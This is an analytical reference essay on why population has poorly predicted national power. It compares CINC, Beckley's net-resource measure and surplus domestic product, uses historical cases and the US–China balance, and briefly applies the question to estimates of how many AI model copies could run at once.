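# Why population size has poorly predicted national power, and what that means for counting AI copies

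## What national power is and where population enters

National power is a state's ability to get what it wants from other states and to resist what they want from it. Population is one of the oldest measures of it, because people pay the taxes, grow the food, make the weapons and serve in the army. But population has been a poor predictor of which state wins. Britain beat Qing China, which had many times its population. The Dutch Republic withstood Spain and then France, Japan beat the Russian Empire, and the Mongols conquered empires that outnumbered them many times over. Populous states have also worn down smaller enemies in long wars, so population clearly matters. It is harder to work out when and how a large population makes a state strong.

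### Power as resources and power as outcomes

Some of the confusion about national power comes from using the word "power" in two senses. It can mean what a state has, such as people, money, factories and soldiers, or what a state gets, so that the powerful side is whichever side prevailed. In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the political scientist Nicholas Kitchen (2026) calls confusing power with the resources that produce it the "vehicle fallacy", and confusing power with its successful exercise the "exercise fallacy".

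Hardly anyone believes that North Vietnam was a stronger country than the United States, which had several times the people, a vastly larger economy and nuclear weapons, and still had all of them after it withdrew from the Vietnam War. But defining power by results implies that North Vietnam was stronger, because the United States failed to get what it wanted there and North Vietnam eventually succeeded. Defining power this way also makes it useless as an explanation. If the stronger side is by definition the side that won, then "Britain won because it was stronger" means only "Britain won because it won", and nobody could have applied the definition before the fighting ended.

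Adding up resources predicts the outcome of the same war no better. An analyst in 1965 who totalled the steel, money and men on each side would have confidently forecast an American victory. Kitchen compares resources to a bottle of whiskey, which can make somebody drunk only if they drink it, and how drunk they get depends on their weight, their habits and the company. Resource figures can also rise without any gain in military strength. Kitchen points out that overruns on a weapons programme, bigger pensions for veterans and corruption in procurement all push up a military budget.

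Kitchen treats power as a probability, an opportunity to prevail, so the stronger side can still lose. The Correlates of War Project, a long-running academic effort to quantify wars and the states that fight them, uses a compatible definition. Its codebook, *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), defines power as a nation's ability to exercise and resist influence. Power in this sense depends partly on material capabilities, but the two are "not identical".

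Kitchen goes further and doubts that national power makes sense as a single abstract quantity, since power exists only between particular actors and over particular issues. This seems right as a warning against ranking nations by power. The objection is weaker for the study of one war, where we know the opponents, the ground and the stakes. A historian can then compare what each side had beforehand with what happened, and look for the factors that came in between.

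The resources a state had beforehand include its latent power, meaning the wealth and population it could draw on to build military force, as distinct from the force it already has. A peasant the state can neither tax nor recruit adds nothing to its army but still counts toward its latent power.

### GDP, GDP per head and CINC

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces in a year. GDP per head is that total divided by the population. Population is therefore a factor in GDP, which equals the number of people multiplied by the average output of each.

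Suppose one country has 400 million people who produce $500 each in a year, and another has 10 million who produce $20,000 each. Both have a GDP of $200 billion. The 400 million will consume most of what they produce, while the 10 million can cover their basic needs and have a great deal left for ships and artillery. GDP measures gross resources, meaning a country's total output before deducting costs, so the two countries score the same. GDP per head reflects the difference in wealth but ignores size, and by that measure a rich city-state outranks most great powers.

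GDP figures are also less reliable than they look. In 2014 Nigeria's statisticians rebased GDP, a periodic revision of how they calculate it, and the country's measured GDP rose by 89 percent overnight. Kitchen comments that no serious scholar would call Nigeria almost twice as powerful as the day before, though a number of the standard formulas for national power would imply that it was.

Scholars of international relations often use an index instead, the Composite Indicator of National Capability, or CINC. The current edition, the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers the years 1816 to 2022, which is too late for the Mongols and for the Dutch wars with Spain and France. CINC has six components:

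- total population and urban population, for the demographic side
- iron and steel production and energy consumption, for industry
- military personnel and military spending, for the armed forces

To score a state in a given year, the compilers calculate its share of the total across all states for each of the six components, then average the six shares with equal weight. In the codebook's example, a state with shares of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 7.6 percent gets a score of 0.031. A score of 1 would mean that one state had 100 percent of every component, including all the world's people, steel and soldiers.

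Two of CINC's six components count people directly, so headcount gets a third of the weight, whatever those people can do. Military personnel is also a headcount, but only of people already in uniform. Suppose country A has 20 percent of the world's people and 20 percent of its city dwellers, but only 2 percent of its steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. Country B has 2 percent of the people, 2 percent of the city dwellers, and 11 percent of each of the other four. Both score 0.08, even though B has five and a half times as much as A on all four measures of industry and military strength. Whether the equal scores are a mistake depends on how fast A could use its people to make steel and raise an army, which CINC doesn't measure.

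The compilers left such things out on purpose. Their codebook describes effective political institutions, competent citizens, a legitimate regime and professional security elites as "far from negligible", but treats them as influences on how efficiently a state uses its capabilities rather than as capabilities themselves. The compilers also left out location and terrain, because their value depends on which two states one is comparing. They acknowledge that their counting rests on the "sometimes questionable" assumption that equal values of an indicator contribute equally to capability, so that one soldier counts the same as any other.

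Equal weighting can also let one wrong entry distort a score. An earlier release listed 15.2 million military personnel for Russia in 2000, a typing error for about one million. When the Correlates of War Project corrected the entry, Russia's score fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

These problems don't make CINC a bad index. Its creators wanted to measure what scholars agree are the main components of material strength, over two centuries and for every kind of state, and they say they weren't trying to build the best predictor of success in war. They treat how far capabilities account for success as an empirical question, and they report "mounting evidence" that capabilities and success differ in important ways. Kitchen mostly criticizes analysts who use the index to forecast anyway, when it has had mixed success even at explaining the past.

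### Three factors

A population and an army are separate quantities, and it helps to write down the steps from one to the other. The following bookkeeping is this reference's own, and should not be mistaken for an established formula:

usable force = population × mobilized share × what each mobilized person contributes

The mobilized share is the fraction of a population that a state can put into its armed forces or war work. Each mobilized person's contribution depends on weapons, training, food and transport, and on how well commanders use their people. The units are arbitrary, so the invented example below sets the contribution of one person mobilized by the large country at 1.

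| | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million | 10 million |
| Mobilized share | 0.5% | 4% |
| People mobilized | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Contribution of each | 1 | 2 |
| Usable force | 500,000 | 800,000 |

The small country has a tenth of the people but fields 1.6 times the force, because it mobilizes eight times as large a share of its population and each person it mobilizes is worth two of the enemy's. Together these advantages multiply its force by sixteen, which outweighs the tenfold gap in population. It needs both, because if its people were no better than the enemy's, it would have 400,000 against 500,000, and if it mobilized no larger a share, its force would be worth only 100,000. Because the factors multiply, a country can make up a very large deficit in population without an overwhelming lead in either the share it mobilizes or the quality of its people.

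The arithmetic is crude in three ways that matter later. First, the factors affect one another. Every farmer the state drafts stops growing food, so raising the mobilized share eventually reduces what each soldier contributes. Second, a rich state can hire soldiers abroad, so it isn't limited to its own population. Third, multiplication assumes that twice as many troops make twice the force, which is false in a mountain pass where only the front ranks can fight.

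The last factor is the easiest to abuse, because someone who already knows who won can give the winner's soldiers whatever value fits the result. That again defines power by outcomes. Saying that each Japanese soldier was worth more explains nothing if the only evidence is that Japan won. The value has to come from something observable without knowing the result, such as the range of the guns, the months of training or whether the supply wagons arrived.

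Four positions on what turns people into power differ mainly over which factor in this product makes the decisive difference. The first is that population is the foundation, because a large population supplies both the army and the economy that sustains it. The second is that only net resources count, meaning what remains of a country's resources after the costs of producing, feeding its people and keeping order. The third is that the state's extraction capacity matters most, meaning its ability to raise taxes, credit and recruits from its society. The fourth is that force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its troops and weapons, outweighs numbers. These factors are harder to separate in a war than in theory, since a surplus helps a state both to spare more people for the army and to equip them better. It is quite possible that different positions are right about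 different wars.

The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence, because training a model takes an enormous amount of computing power, but its owner can then run many copies of it at once. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks the reader to imagine it with 50 million people. An earlier Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, compared a hypothetical several hundred million copies with the US armed forces and the world's working-age population. Estimates from real hardware have since reached that range. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that the company could run about 7 million human-equivalent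 workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and only on tasks that AI could already do. A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, worked from projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need, which limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They concluded that hardware produced through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of copies of the most capable models at once, or about 1.9 billion of a cheaper one, compared with a US population of 342 million. Running day and night, the 1.9 billion would match the working hours of 8 billion full-time employees. Li and Bye add that such comparisons count only hours and that the quality of the work varies, so in the terms of the bookkeeping above, they have estimated a population but not the other two factors.

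## The case that population is the foundation of power

A state can't raise a big army without a lot of people, which is the simplest reason to treat population as the foundation of power. The political scientist John Mearsheimer builds on this in *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argues that population and wealth are the two main ingredients of latent power, and that a state needs plenty of both to become a great power, roughly one that could hold its own in a serious war against the strongest state.

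### Why big armies need big populations

Mearsheimer's military argument depends on his view that armies win the wars between great powers. Navies and air forces can help, but they can't conquer territory by themselves and are not much good at forcing another state to give it up. An army must be large to take ground from a great power, and only a populous country can supply a large one. He gives Israel and Sweden as examples of states that are too small. Israel then had 6 million people and Sweden 8.9 million, while Russia had 147 million, the United States 281 million and China 1.24 billion. If Israel put a tenth of its population in uniform, which no economy could sustain for long, it would have 600,000 troops, a number China could match by calling up one person in every 2,000.

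He also argues that only a large population can produce great total wealth. Great-power wars are expensive. The United States spent about $306 billion fighting the Axis powers between 1941 and 1945, roughly three times its total output in 1940. A small country can be very rich per person and still have far less total wealth than such a war consumes.

Mearsheimer names wealth and population as the ingredients of latent power but measures it by wealth alone. He thinks a country needs a large population to become very wealthy but can have a large population without becoming very wealthy, so a wealth figure tells us something about both ingredients and a population figure doesn't. Ranking countries by population during the Cold War would have put China and India far ahead of the United States and the Soviet Union.

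Wealth is less closely tied to population than Mearsheimer suggests. By his own figures, Britain held close to 70 percent of the wealth of Europe's great powers between 1840 and 1860, while France, which had more people, never held more than 16 percent. Great wealth evidently required many millions of people, but not the largest population.

For the years from 1816 to 1960, his measure averages iron and steel production and energy consumption, the two industrial components of CINC, and leaves out CINC's population and military figures. Total output would have been a poor measure because it put Russia about level with Britain for the century after 1815, when Russia's many peasants ate much of what they grew.

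Mearsheimer's best evidence for population is the reversal between France and Germany. In 1830 France had about 2.5 times as many people as Prussia, the state that later unified Germany. By 1913 Germany had about 1.7 times as many people as France and was roughly three times as wealthy. Mearsheimer thinks the shift in population was the main cause of the shift in wealth, and faster German industrialization a lesser one. But the two seem to have mattered about equally by 1913, when Germany's wealth per person was about 1.8 times France's, a lead similar to its lead in population. Birth rates, which were unusually low in France and high in Germany, explain only part of the population shift. Prussia had 19.3 million people in 1865, and the new Germany had 34.6 million in 1870. Bismarck added most of those 15 million people by war and diplomacy, so Prussia's existing power helped it gain some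 of the population that made Germany powerful.

### Population as a ceiling

In *World Politics* (1958), A.F.K. Organski, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, introduced power transition theory to explain why power passes from one country to another. According to the theory, countries industrialize at different times and speeds, and each gains power quickly while industrializing. He also summarized this process in an encyclopedia article, *Power Transition*.

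In Organski's account, a country begins in the stage of potential power. Most of its people farm for subsistence, its government is inefficient, and ordinary people have little to do with it except pay taxes. The country may be enormous and still weak, because nobody has organized its people and materials. In the stage of transitional growth, it industrializes, its death rate drops, its population usually grows, and the central government extends its control. In power maturity, growth slows. A mature country can keep getting richer and still lose power, because power is relative and the countries behind it are now growing faster. Organski thought automation might give mature countries one more burst of power, though he expected automation to eventually destroy the nation-state.

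How badly a newly industrialized country upsets the existing order depends on how fast it industrializes and how big it is. Belgium industrialized early but had little effect on the balance of power because its population was so small. Organski wrote that India, by contrast, would become one of the most powerful nations on earth if it industrialized fully, and that other governments already treated it with some deference for that reason.

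In a 1958 review of *Population and World Politics*, a collection of papers mostly by demographers and economists, Organski called population size the most important determinant of national power. He listed two others, economic development and the efficiency of a country's political structure. China was "already large and politically efficient", he wrote, so if it industrialized successfully it would become the most powerful nation in the world. He and Katherine Organski published a book on the subject, *Population and World Power*, in 1961. His 1958 judgement that China was politically efficient has not aged well. Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward that same year, an industrialization drive that ended in one of the worst famines in history.

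The demographer Kingsley Davis, whose paper Organski singled out from the collection, argued that the number and type of a country's people influence its power indirectly, through its economic and social organization. He proposed national income as the best single index of power. It still depends on the number of people, but weights them by what they earn.

In *Regional Challenge*, Organski's successors Jacek Kugler and Ronald Tammen explain more carefully why population should matter most in the long run. They start from how fast the three determinants of power change. A government can do little to change the size of its population in the short term. Productivity can change faster. Political capacity, which includes a government's ability to draw resources from its people, is so volatile that they don't try to predict it. They call population the "sine qua non" of great-power status because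 it sets the size of the pool that everything else draws on.

Kugler and Tammen's argument that population is decisive requires convergence as well as slow change. Convergence is the idea that poor countries with capable governments grow faster than rich ones until their output per head catches up. Suppose country A has four times the people of country B and a tenth of B's output per head. A's economy is then 40 percent the size of B's. The two economies are equal when A's output per head reaches a quarter of B's, and A's economy will be four times as large if its output per head ever catches up completely. B can delay this by growing faster itself, but once output per head is equal, population alone determines the relative size of the two economies, and in this sense it limits how large A's can become compared with B's.

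A great deal therefore depends on whether convergence happens, and Kugler and Tammen accept that in some countries it doesn't. Where productivity is low and the government is weak, population can grow as fast as output, and the country falls into a poverty trap in which a high ceiling is of little practical use.

### Weak giants

On this view, a large population is necessary for great power but not sufficient, and Mearsheimer and Organski both expect a populous country without industry to be weak. The defeats of Russia and Qing China are therefore consistent with it. Russia had the largest population in Europe throughout the nineteenth century, yet it lost the Crimean War and the Russo-Japanese War and left the First World War defeated. Qing China had the largest population in the world and lost to Britain. A small country that became a great power and stayed one would refute the view, as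 would a populous country that industrialized under an effective government and remained weak.

Mearsheimer goes further and argues that even a correct measure of power would not reliably predict who wins a war. When Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812, he had 674,000 troops available against a Russian regular army of 409,000, and his troops were better. By January 1813 he had 93,000 left to fight the Russians. Mearsheimer concludes that the weaker state won because of the weather, disease and the Russians' decision to retreat and burn the country behind them. He still thinks greater material resources improve a state's odds, most of all in long wars of attrition.

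The defence is logically sound, but it makes the view much less useful in the cases where people most want an answer. Britain and China both had enough people to be great powers in 1840, so treating population as a necessary condition can't explain why Britain won the First Opium War.

### How small is too small

A small country can be a great power for a while. The Dutch Republic and Sweden both were for much of the seventeenth century, with no more than a few million people each. That is several generations, so discounting them because their power didn't last sounds like special pleading. The minimum population a great power needs probably rises with the populations of its rivals. Kugler and Tammen point out that France, England and Germany competed for global dominance when most of the world had yet to industrialize, and that none of them alone can now compete with countries as populous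 as America, Russia, China or India. The Alexander Hamilton Society, an American foreign-policy organization, claims only that few states have become great powers without demographic weight in the world or in their own region.

Organski limited his theory to the period from about 1750 to perhaps 2050, when he guessed every country would have industrialized. The Mongols and the Dutch wars with Spain and France therefore fall outside it. Others think population mattered more in the earlier period. Karl Zinsmeister writes in *National Security Implications of Population* that population was probably the most important determinant of national power for nearly all of the past five thousand years, until the last hundred. This view has some merit, because output per head varied much less between countries before industry, so population was a fair guide to resources. But it makes the Mongol conquests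 harder to explain.

The other half of the claim is that if two countries have the same income per head, the larger one is stronger. If both can spare the same share of their people and output, the larger country has more of each to use. It also benefits because some costs don't grow with population. Designing a fighter aircraft costs about the same whether ten million taxpayers pay for it or three hundred million. The claim is only about latent power, though. Mearsheimer notes that Japan had a larger economy than the Soviet Union by 1987 but still wasn't a great power, because it depended on the United States for its security and the United States preferred to keep it that way.

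Statistics on insurgencies also offer some evidence that population is a source of power, at least for resisting foreign intervention. In *Country Size*, Christopher Lawrence reports that insurgents won eight of ten conflicts in which a foreign power intervened and the local population was above 9 million. They won all seven in an earlier set of cases from countries of about that size or larger. These samples are tiny, and insurgents also did well in countries with a large area or long borders, so it's hard to know how much of the effect is due to population. Lawrence says he isn't sure of the cause. If the effect is real, a large population may make a country hard to subdue even when its government is too weak to use that population abroad.

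### China and India as a test

China is the best test of Organski's forecast, because he made it decades before China's growth began. In 1980 China had nearly a billion people and an economy perhaps a tenth the size of America's. *U.S.–China Competition* (2024), an article that updates Organski's theory, gives the following figures for about 2023. The last row divides output by population.

| | United States | China |
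|---|---|---|
| Population | 340 million | 1.41 billion |
| Total output | $26.85 trillion | $19.37 trillion |
| Output per head | about $79,000 | about $13,700 |

China's total output was 72 percent of America's, though its output per head was only 17 percent of America's. With the same output per head but America's population, China's economy would have been about $4.7 trillion, too small to be considered a challenge to the United States. Technology shows a similar pattern. The same article puts China's capability in innovation and advanced industry in 2020 at 139 percent of America's in total, but 75 percent after adjusting for size.

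Organski was right that an industrializing China would become the main rival to the United States. He was much more cautious about whether a great war would follow, as Kim and Gates (2015) point out in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*. His prediction that China would become the most powerful country has not yet come true. The Lowy Institute's Asia Power Index for 2023 still ranked the United States ahead in both economic and military capability. At market exchange rates, China's economy has also shrunk relative to the American economy since 2021, although adjusted for China's lower prices it has been the larger of the two since the mid-2010s.

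China's economy took off after its economic policy changed around 1980. China had already been the world's most populous country for a very long time, so population doesn't explain the timing, but it does explain why the same growth would have mattered so much less in a country of 10 million.

Scholars who agree that population is fundamental have still disagreed about the future. In the early 2000s Kugler and Tammen expected China to overtake the United States within thirty to fifty years because it had four times as many people. They thought the gap in numbers couldn't close, since birth rates were higher in Asia. Mearsheimer used population to forecast nearly the reverse. In *U.S. Power in the 21st Century* (2004), a Globalist article based on a speech he gave that year, he expected America to grow more powerful because the United Nations projected that its population would rise by 44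 percent by 2050, while China's would rise by only 9 percent and age fast.

Mearsheimer was closer on births. Chinese women were having about 1.2 children each in 2021 and American women about 1.7, when a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. But China's population is so large that half of it would still be twice America's. At today's numbers, China needs about 24 percent of American output per head to match America's total output. If its population halved and America's stayed the same, it would need 48 percent, which is harder to reach but still well below America's level.

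India is harder for this view to explain. It has passed China as the world's most populous country, and the two had roughly similar incomes per head around 1980. Yet India's output is only about $4 trillion a year, around a fifth of China's. Kugler and Tammen don't expect India to reach the top until the second half of this century, so its weakness today doesn't contradict them. But population size alone gave no reason in 1980 to expect that two countries with similar potential and similar starting incomes would end up so far apart within a working lifetime.

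## The case that only the surplus above costs counts

China and India were both populous and poor in 1980, and neither could spare much for anything beyond keeping its people alive. On the second view of power, this is the main reason populous but poor countries are weak. Only net resources count, meaning what is left of a country's production after its people's needs are met. A farmer who grows just enough to feed a family adds to the country's population and GDP but leaves the state nothing to spend on a navy.

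The political scientist Michael Beckley made the best-known modern case for counting only the surplus in *The Power of Nations* (2018). He argues that scholars have overrated countries, especially poor, populous ones, because they add up gross resources without subtracting costs.

### What gross measures leave in

Beckley divides the costs into production, welfare and security. Production costs are what a country uses up or damages in making things, such as raw materials and clean water. Welfare costs are what it spends on its people's basic needs, including food, health care and schooling. Security costs are what it spends on policing its people and protecting them from attack.

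GDP deducts very little of this. Statisticians leave out the materials that one firm buys from another, to avoid counting them twice, but they don't subtract worn-out machines or polluted rivers. They also count a peasant's rice as output even if the peasant's family eats all of it. Similarly, in a count of soldiers, one needed to control a rebellious province counts as much as one who is free to fight abroad. Beckley writes that a big country may have a vast output and a large army but also "massive welfare and security burdens".

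These omissions matter most for poor countries. Suppose a person needs $500 a year to live. Basic needs then take five-sixths of output in a country that produces $600 per head, and one-twelfth in a country that produces $6,000. A gross measure leaves out this deduction in both countries, but the error is ten times as large a share of output in the poor one, and the total error grows with population.

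In *Back to Bipolarity*, the political scientist Jennifer Lind (2024) lists CINC rankings that few experts would accept. The index shows the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, just as the Soviet Union was falling behind in technology. It also puts China close to parity with the United States in the 1980s, and ranks India as the world's third most powerful country in 2007, well ahead of Britain, France and Germany.

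Lind compared the great powers of 1820 to 1990 with the leading state of the time, which was Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States afterwards. The median great power had 1.75 times as many military personnel as the leading state but spent about half as much on its forces. The leaders may have managed with smaller armies partly because the sea protected them. Still, ranking countries by army size would usually have put the strongest one below its rivals.

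### How the formula works

The obvious remedy is to subtract each country's liabilities from its assets. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a set of reviews of Beckley's book on American power, describes him doing this. But nobody has the data to do it for many countries over two centuries, so for his historical tests Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per head instead.

Write Y for a country's total output and N for its population. Output per head is Y/N, so the score is

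Y × (Y/N) = Y²/N

If the population grows and total output stays the same, the score falls, because the same output supports more people. If the population grows and output per head stays the same, the score rises in proportion, because Y and N grow at the same rate and Y counts twice. A small group of newcomers raises the score if each of them produces more than half the existing average, and lowers it if they produce less.

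Suppose one country has 13 times the people of another and twice the output. On Beckley's measure, its score is 2²/13, or about 0.31, relative to 1 for the smaller country, so the smaller country scores a little over three times higher. By GDP, the larger country would look twice as strong. The example is close to a real one. Reardon (2019) reports in *Article Review 122* that Beckley's measure gives Britain about three times China's power in 1870. After the Opium Wars, that is more believable than a figure that puts China ahead.

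Multiplying by GDP per head is an odd way to subtract costs, however. Anders, Fariss and Markowitz (2020), in *Bread Before Guns or Butter*, subtract them directly. They divide GDP into subsistence income, which covers the population's basic needs, and a surplus that a government could spend on arms or on anything else. They call the second part surplus domestic product. If s is what one person needs for subsistence, then

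surplus domestic product = N × (Y/N − s)

When output per head equals s, the surplus is zero, even if the population is ten times as large.

The two imaginary countries from the start of this reference, each with a GDP of $200 billion, show how much the two net measures can differ. The table assumes that subsistence costs $400 a year.

| | Large poor country | Small rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 400 million | 10 million |
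| Output per head | $500 | $20,000 |
| GDP | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Surplus domestic product | $40 billion | $196 billion |
| GDP × GDP per head (small country = 100) | 2.5 | 100 |

The small country has about five times the surplus but forty times the score on Beckley's measure. The surplus figure depends heavily on the assumed cost of subsistence. At $500 the large country would have no surplus, and at $250 it would have half as much as the small one. This makes surplus an awkward measure for poor countries, since historians can only estimate what a peasant needed to survive, and that amount varied with climate and diet.

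Anyone who produces more than subsistence adds to a country's surplus domestic product, but a worker who produces several times what he needs can still lower the country's score on Beckley's measure if his compatriots are much richer. Deducting the cost of living can't justify counting him as a loss. Once output per head is far above subsistence, the deduction is a small part of the total and hardly changes the comparison between countries.

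Beckley also gives output per head so much weight because of efficiency. Reardon explains that countries with more productive workers, better technology and stronger research institutions get more military capability from the same spending. Beckley had already suggested in The American Prospect's *defining decline* (2012) that each dollar a developed country spends on innovation or its forces may bring a greater return. His formula therefore combines a claim about how much a country can spare with a claim about how well it uses what it spends. In the first section's terms, it affects both the mobilized share and what each mobilized person contributes. If the formula predicts wars well, either claim could be the reason.

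### Germany against Russia, and the United States against the Soviet Union

By Angus Maddison's estimates, which Lind and many others use, Germany and the Russian Empire had about the same total output in 1913, but Russia had roughly 2.4 times as many people. When outputs are equal, a country's score under Beckley's formula is inversely proportional to its population, so Germany scores about two and a half times as high. Russia collapsed in 1917 and gave up vast territories the following year, even though Germany had kept most of its army in the west. The revolution that began the collapse started with protests over bread in the capital, as one would expect in a country that went to war with little surplus.

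The Soviet Union is harder to judge. Lind puts its total output at about 44 percent of America's at its peak, and its output per head at no more than 37 percent. Multiplying the two gives a score of about 16 percent of America's, while CINC ranked the Soviet Union first. Reardon notes that the net measure shows a long Soviet decline in years when the gross measures show a rise. The Soviet government had large welfare costs and also paid to support its allies in Eastern Europe.

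But some of the Soviet weakness came from inefficiency. The country spent 2 to 3 percent of its GDP on military research and development, yet was a generation or more behind the United States in fifteen of the twenty most important military technologies. A score of 16 percent also makes it hard to understand how the Soviet Union competed with the United States for four decades. Its leaders managed this partly by spending 12 to 14 percent of GDP on the military and leaving their people short of basic consumer goods.

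Reardon finds these case studies the most revealing part of Beckley's article. They are also the part most prone to hindsight, because everyone knows that Britain beat China and that the Soviet Union broke up. Kitchen complains that scholars often check a measure of power with a "smell test", asking whether the ranking looks right to someone who already knows the history. A fairer test includes every war of a certain kind, not just the ones that suit the argument.

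### Predicting wars and disputes

Beckley ran such a test on 54 wars between two sides from 1816 to 2010. For each measure, he checked how often the side with more of it won. He did the same for 276 militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

| | GDP | CINC | GDP × GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 wars | 68% | 70% | 78% |
| 276 disputes | 64% | 64% | 70% |

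All three measures did better than chance, which is about 50%, and Beckley's did best on both sets. He also replicated 24 published studies and substituted his measure for the original one to see whether their statistical models would fit the data better. Reardon concludes that these broader tests support Beckley's argument but show a much smaller advantage than his case studies would suggest. Beckley calls gross measures "logically unsound", yet they correctly predicted nearly two-thirds of the disputes.

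The advantage looks even smaller when the percentages for wars are converted to counts. Beckley's measure was right in 42 of the 54 wars, CINC in 38 and GDP in 37, a difference of only four or five wars. In the best case for Beckley, his measure was right in four wars that CINC got wrong, and CINC was never right where his measure was wrong. Four tosses of a fair coin all come up heads one time in sixteen, so even this would be only moderate evidence that his measure is better. CINC was probably right in some wars that his measure got wrong, which would make the evidence weaker.

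The disputes provide more cases, and the gap there is about sixteen. But most of the disputes that only Beckley's measure gets right involve Russia, China or Israel. These countries clashed repeatedly with some of the same opponents, so their disputes are not independent tests. If the measure is right about Israel and a particular neighbour once, it will probably be right the next time for the same reasons. Israel's victories could also have other explanations, since a country with a high income per head usually has better-educated soldiers and can afford to train them for longer.

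Russia and China fit the theory better, because they were populous and poor for most of the period. Reardon suspects that net measures beat gross ones mainly for countries like these. When two countries have similar incomes per head, GDP and Beckley's measure nearly always agree on which is stronger. Reardon's reading of the tests seems right. The result would still be important, because the wars in which population misled people most were usually ones that a poor and populous country lost.

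Anders, Fariss and Markowitz also tested whether surplus domestic product helps explain how much governments spend on weapons. Theories of arming predict that this spending depends partly on how power is distributed among other states. The prediction gets mixed support in models that measure power by GDP and strong support in models that use surplus domestic product. This suggests that governments behave as though they care more about each other's surplus than about total output. But governments can misjudge their rivals, so a measure that predicts how they arm might be worse at predicting who wins.

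### The wars that don't happen

All tests of this kind are subject to selection effects, because the wars that researchers can observe differ systematically from those that were avoided. If both sides can see who would win, the weaker one will often give way without a fight. The wars that do occur therefore include unusually many in which the outcome was doubtful or the apparently weaker side had an advantage that the figures don't capture.

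Suppose that in each of 100 quarrels, one side has a clear lead on some measure of power. In 80 of them, the weaker side sees that it would lose and concedes. In the other 20, the weaker side has a mountain range or a secret ally, so it fights, and it wins nine times. The side with the lead therefore prevails in 91 of the 100 quarrels. A researcher who studied only the wars would find that this side won 11 out of 20, and might conclude that the measure predicts outcomes barely better than a coin toss.

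Selection can also make a measure look too good. Governments that can choose when to fight tend to attack countries they expect to beat, so many of the wars in the data are easy victories. For both reasons, Beckley's 78 percent isn't a reliable estimate of how often the higher-scoring side would win a war between two countries picked at random.

The comparison between measures can also be biased by which disputes become wars, though less so, because all the measures are tested on the same wars. If governments already take account of how rich their opponents are per head, the most lopsided contests by Beckley's measure never become wars, and the data understate how useful it is. If the rulers of populous countries overrate their strength because of their numbers, they will fight and lose wars they should have avoided. GDP gets those wars wrong and Beckley's measure gets them right, so the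 data would overstate its advantage across all disputes. Adding disputes that stopped short of war helps a little, because it includes cases where a threat was enough, but it still omits cases where one side was so clearly stronger that it never had to make a threat.

### How powerful is China now?

Beckley wrote his article partly to argue that China remains far weaker than the United States, and most of the argument about his measure since then has been about China. Pomeroy and Beckley (2019) debated the measurement of power almost at once in *Correspondence*, in the journal that had published his article. The argument is hard to settle partly because reasonable choices give extremely different answers. The table combines two figures from Lind with three calculated from 2023 output at market exchange rates, about $17.8 trillion for China and $27.4 trillion for the United States. Those totals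 put China's GDP at 65 percent of America's. The 72 percent in the previous section came from an earlier estimate.

| Measure | China as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|
| GDP, adjusted for local prices | 130 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | 65 |
| GDP at market rates minus $1,000 per head | 61 |
| GDP × GDP per head, adjusted for local prices | 36 |
| GDP × GDP per head at market rates | 10 |

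Subtracting a basic living cost from each country's GDP barely changes the comparison, because China's output per head is now many times what subsistence requires. The strict surplus argument therefore no longer implies that China is weak. Beckley's formula gives China a much lower score because it also assumes that a richer country uses each dollar better. The formula squares total output, which magnifies any uncertainty about how to convert Chinese prices into American ones.

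Which prices to use depends on what a country is buying. China pays its soldiers and most of its shipyard workers at Chinese wages, so market exchange rates make its forces look smaller than they are. Lind cites an estimate that adjusting for local prices would add well over $100 billion to China's military spending. The political science blog Duck of Minerva raised the same objection to Beckley in 2012, noting that a low income per head can make it cheaper to build and maintain an army. The market exchange rate is the better guide for imported oil or foreign machine tools.

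Lind accepts Beckley's measure but thinks he draws the wrong conclusion from it. For each country that historians agree was a great power between 1820 and 1990, she calculated its score as a percentage of the leading state's. The median was 15 percent, and the middle half of the scores ran from 8 to 28 percent. China's 36 percent is therefore high for a great power, and more than twice the Soviet Union's score at its peak. China also spends only about 2 percent of its GDP on defence, so it could raise its spending a great deal before reaching the Soviet level. Lind concludes that China is already a superpower, and that it doesn't need to catch up with the United States to be a serious rival.

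Beckley and Lind disagree less than they seem to. A country can lag far behind the leader, as Beckley says of China, and still wage a long and dangerous competition with it, as Lind says. But Lind's threshold, the median of her list of great powers, is not very demanding. The list includes Austria and Italy, and their place on it hardly shows that they could have fought Britain on nearly equal terms. Passing the median makes China formidable, but it doesn't show who would win a war.

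Her results also pose a problem for Beckley. She checked which of three economic measures separated the great powers on the list from other countries. GDP per head did not, since many small countries are rich. Beckley's formula did, but so did plain GDP. If subtracting costs were essential to measuring power, GDP would probably have done noticeably worse.

Lind also objects that averages hide China's richer regions. Several hundred million people in poor inland provinces pull down the country's output per head, but Beijing and Shanghai alone have close to 50 million people living at a much higher level, and advanced weapons come from rich cities like these. Duck of Minerva similarly compared China's middle class of about 250 million with the entire American population of 307 million, and doubted that the 750 million poorer Chinese reduced the country's military capabilities.

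Beckley's measure works badly for countries with large internal gaps in productivity. Suppose a country of 300 million people who produce $40,000 each absorbs 900 million who produce $4,000 each. Total output rises by 30 percent, and the newcomers produce several times what they need to live, yet the country's score falls by more than half. Some reduction would make sense if the poorer regions were expensive to govern and defend, but the formula applies it without any evidence about those costs. For a country as uneven as China, surplus domestic product is probably the better guide to what the government could spend, and Beckley's measure works best as a rough allowance for technology and organization.

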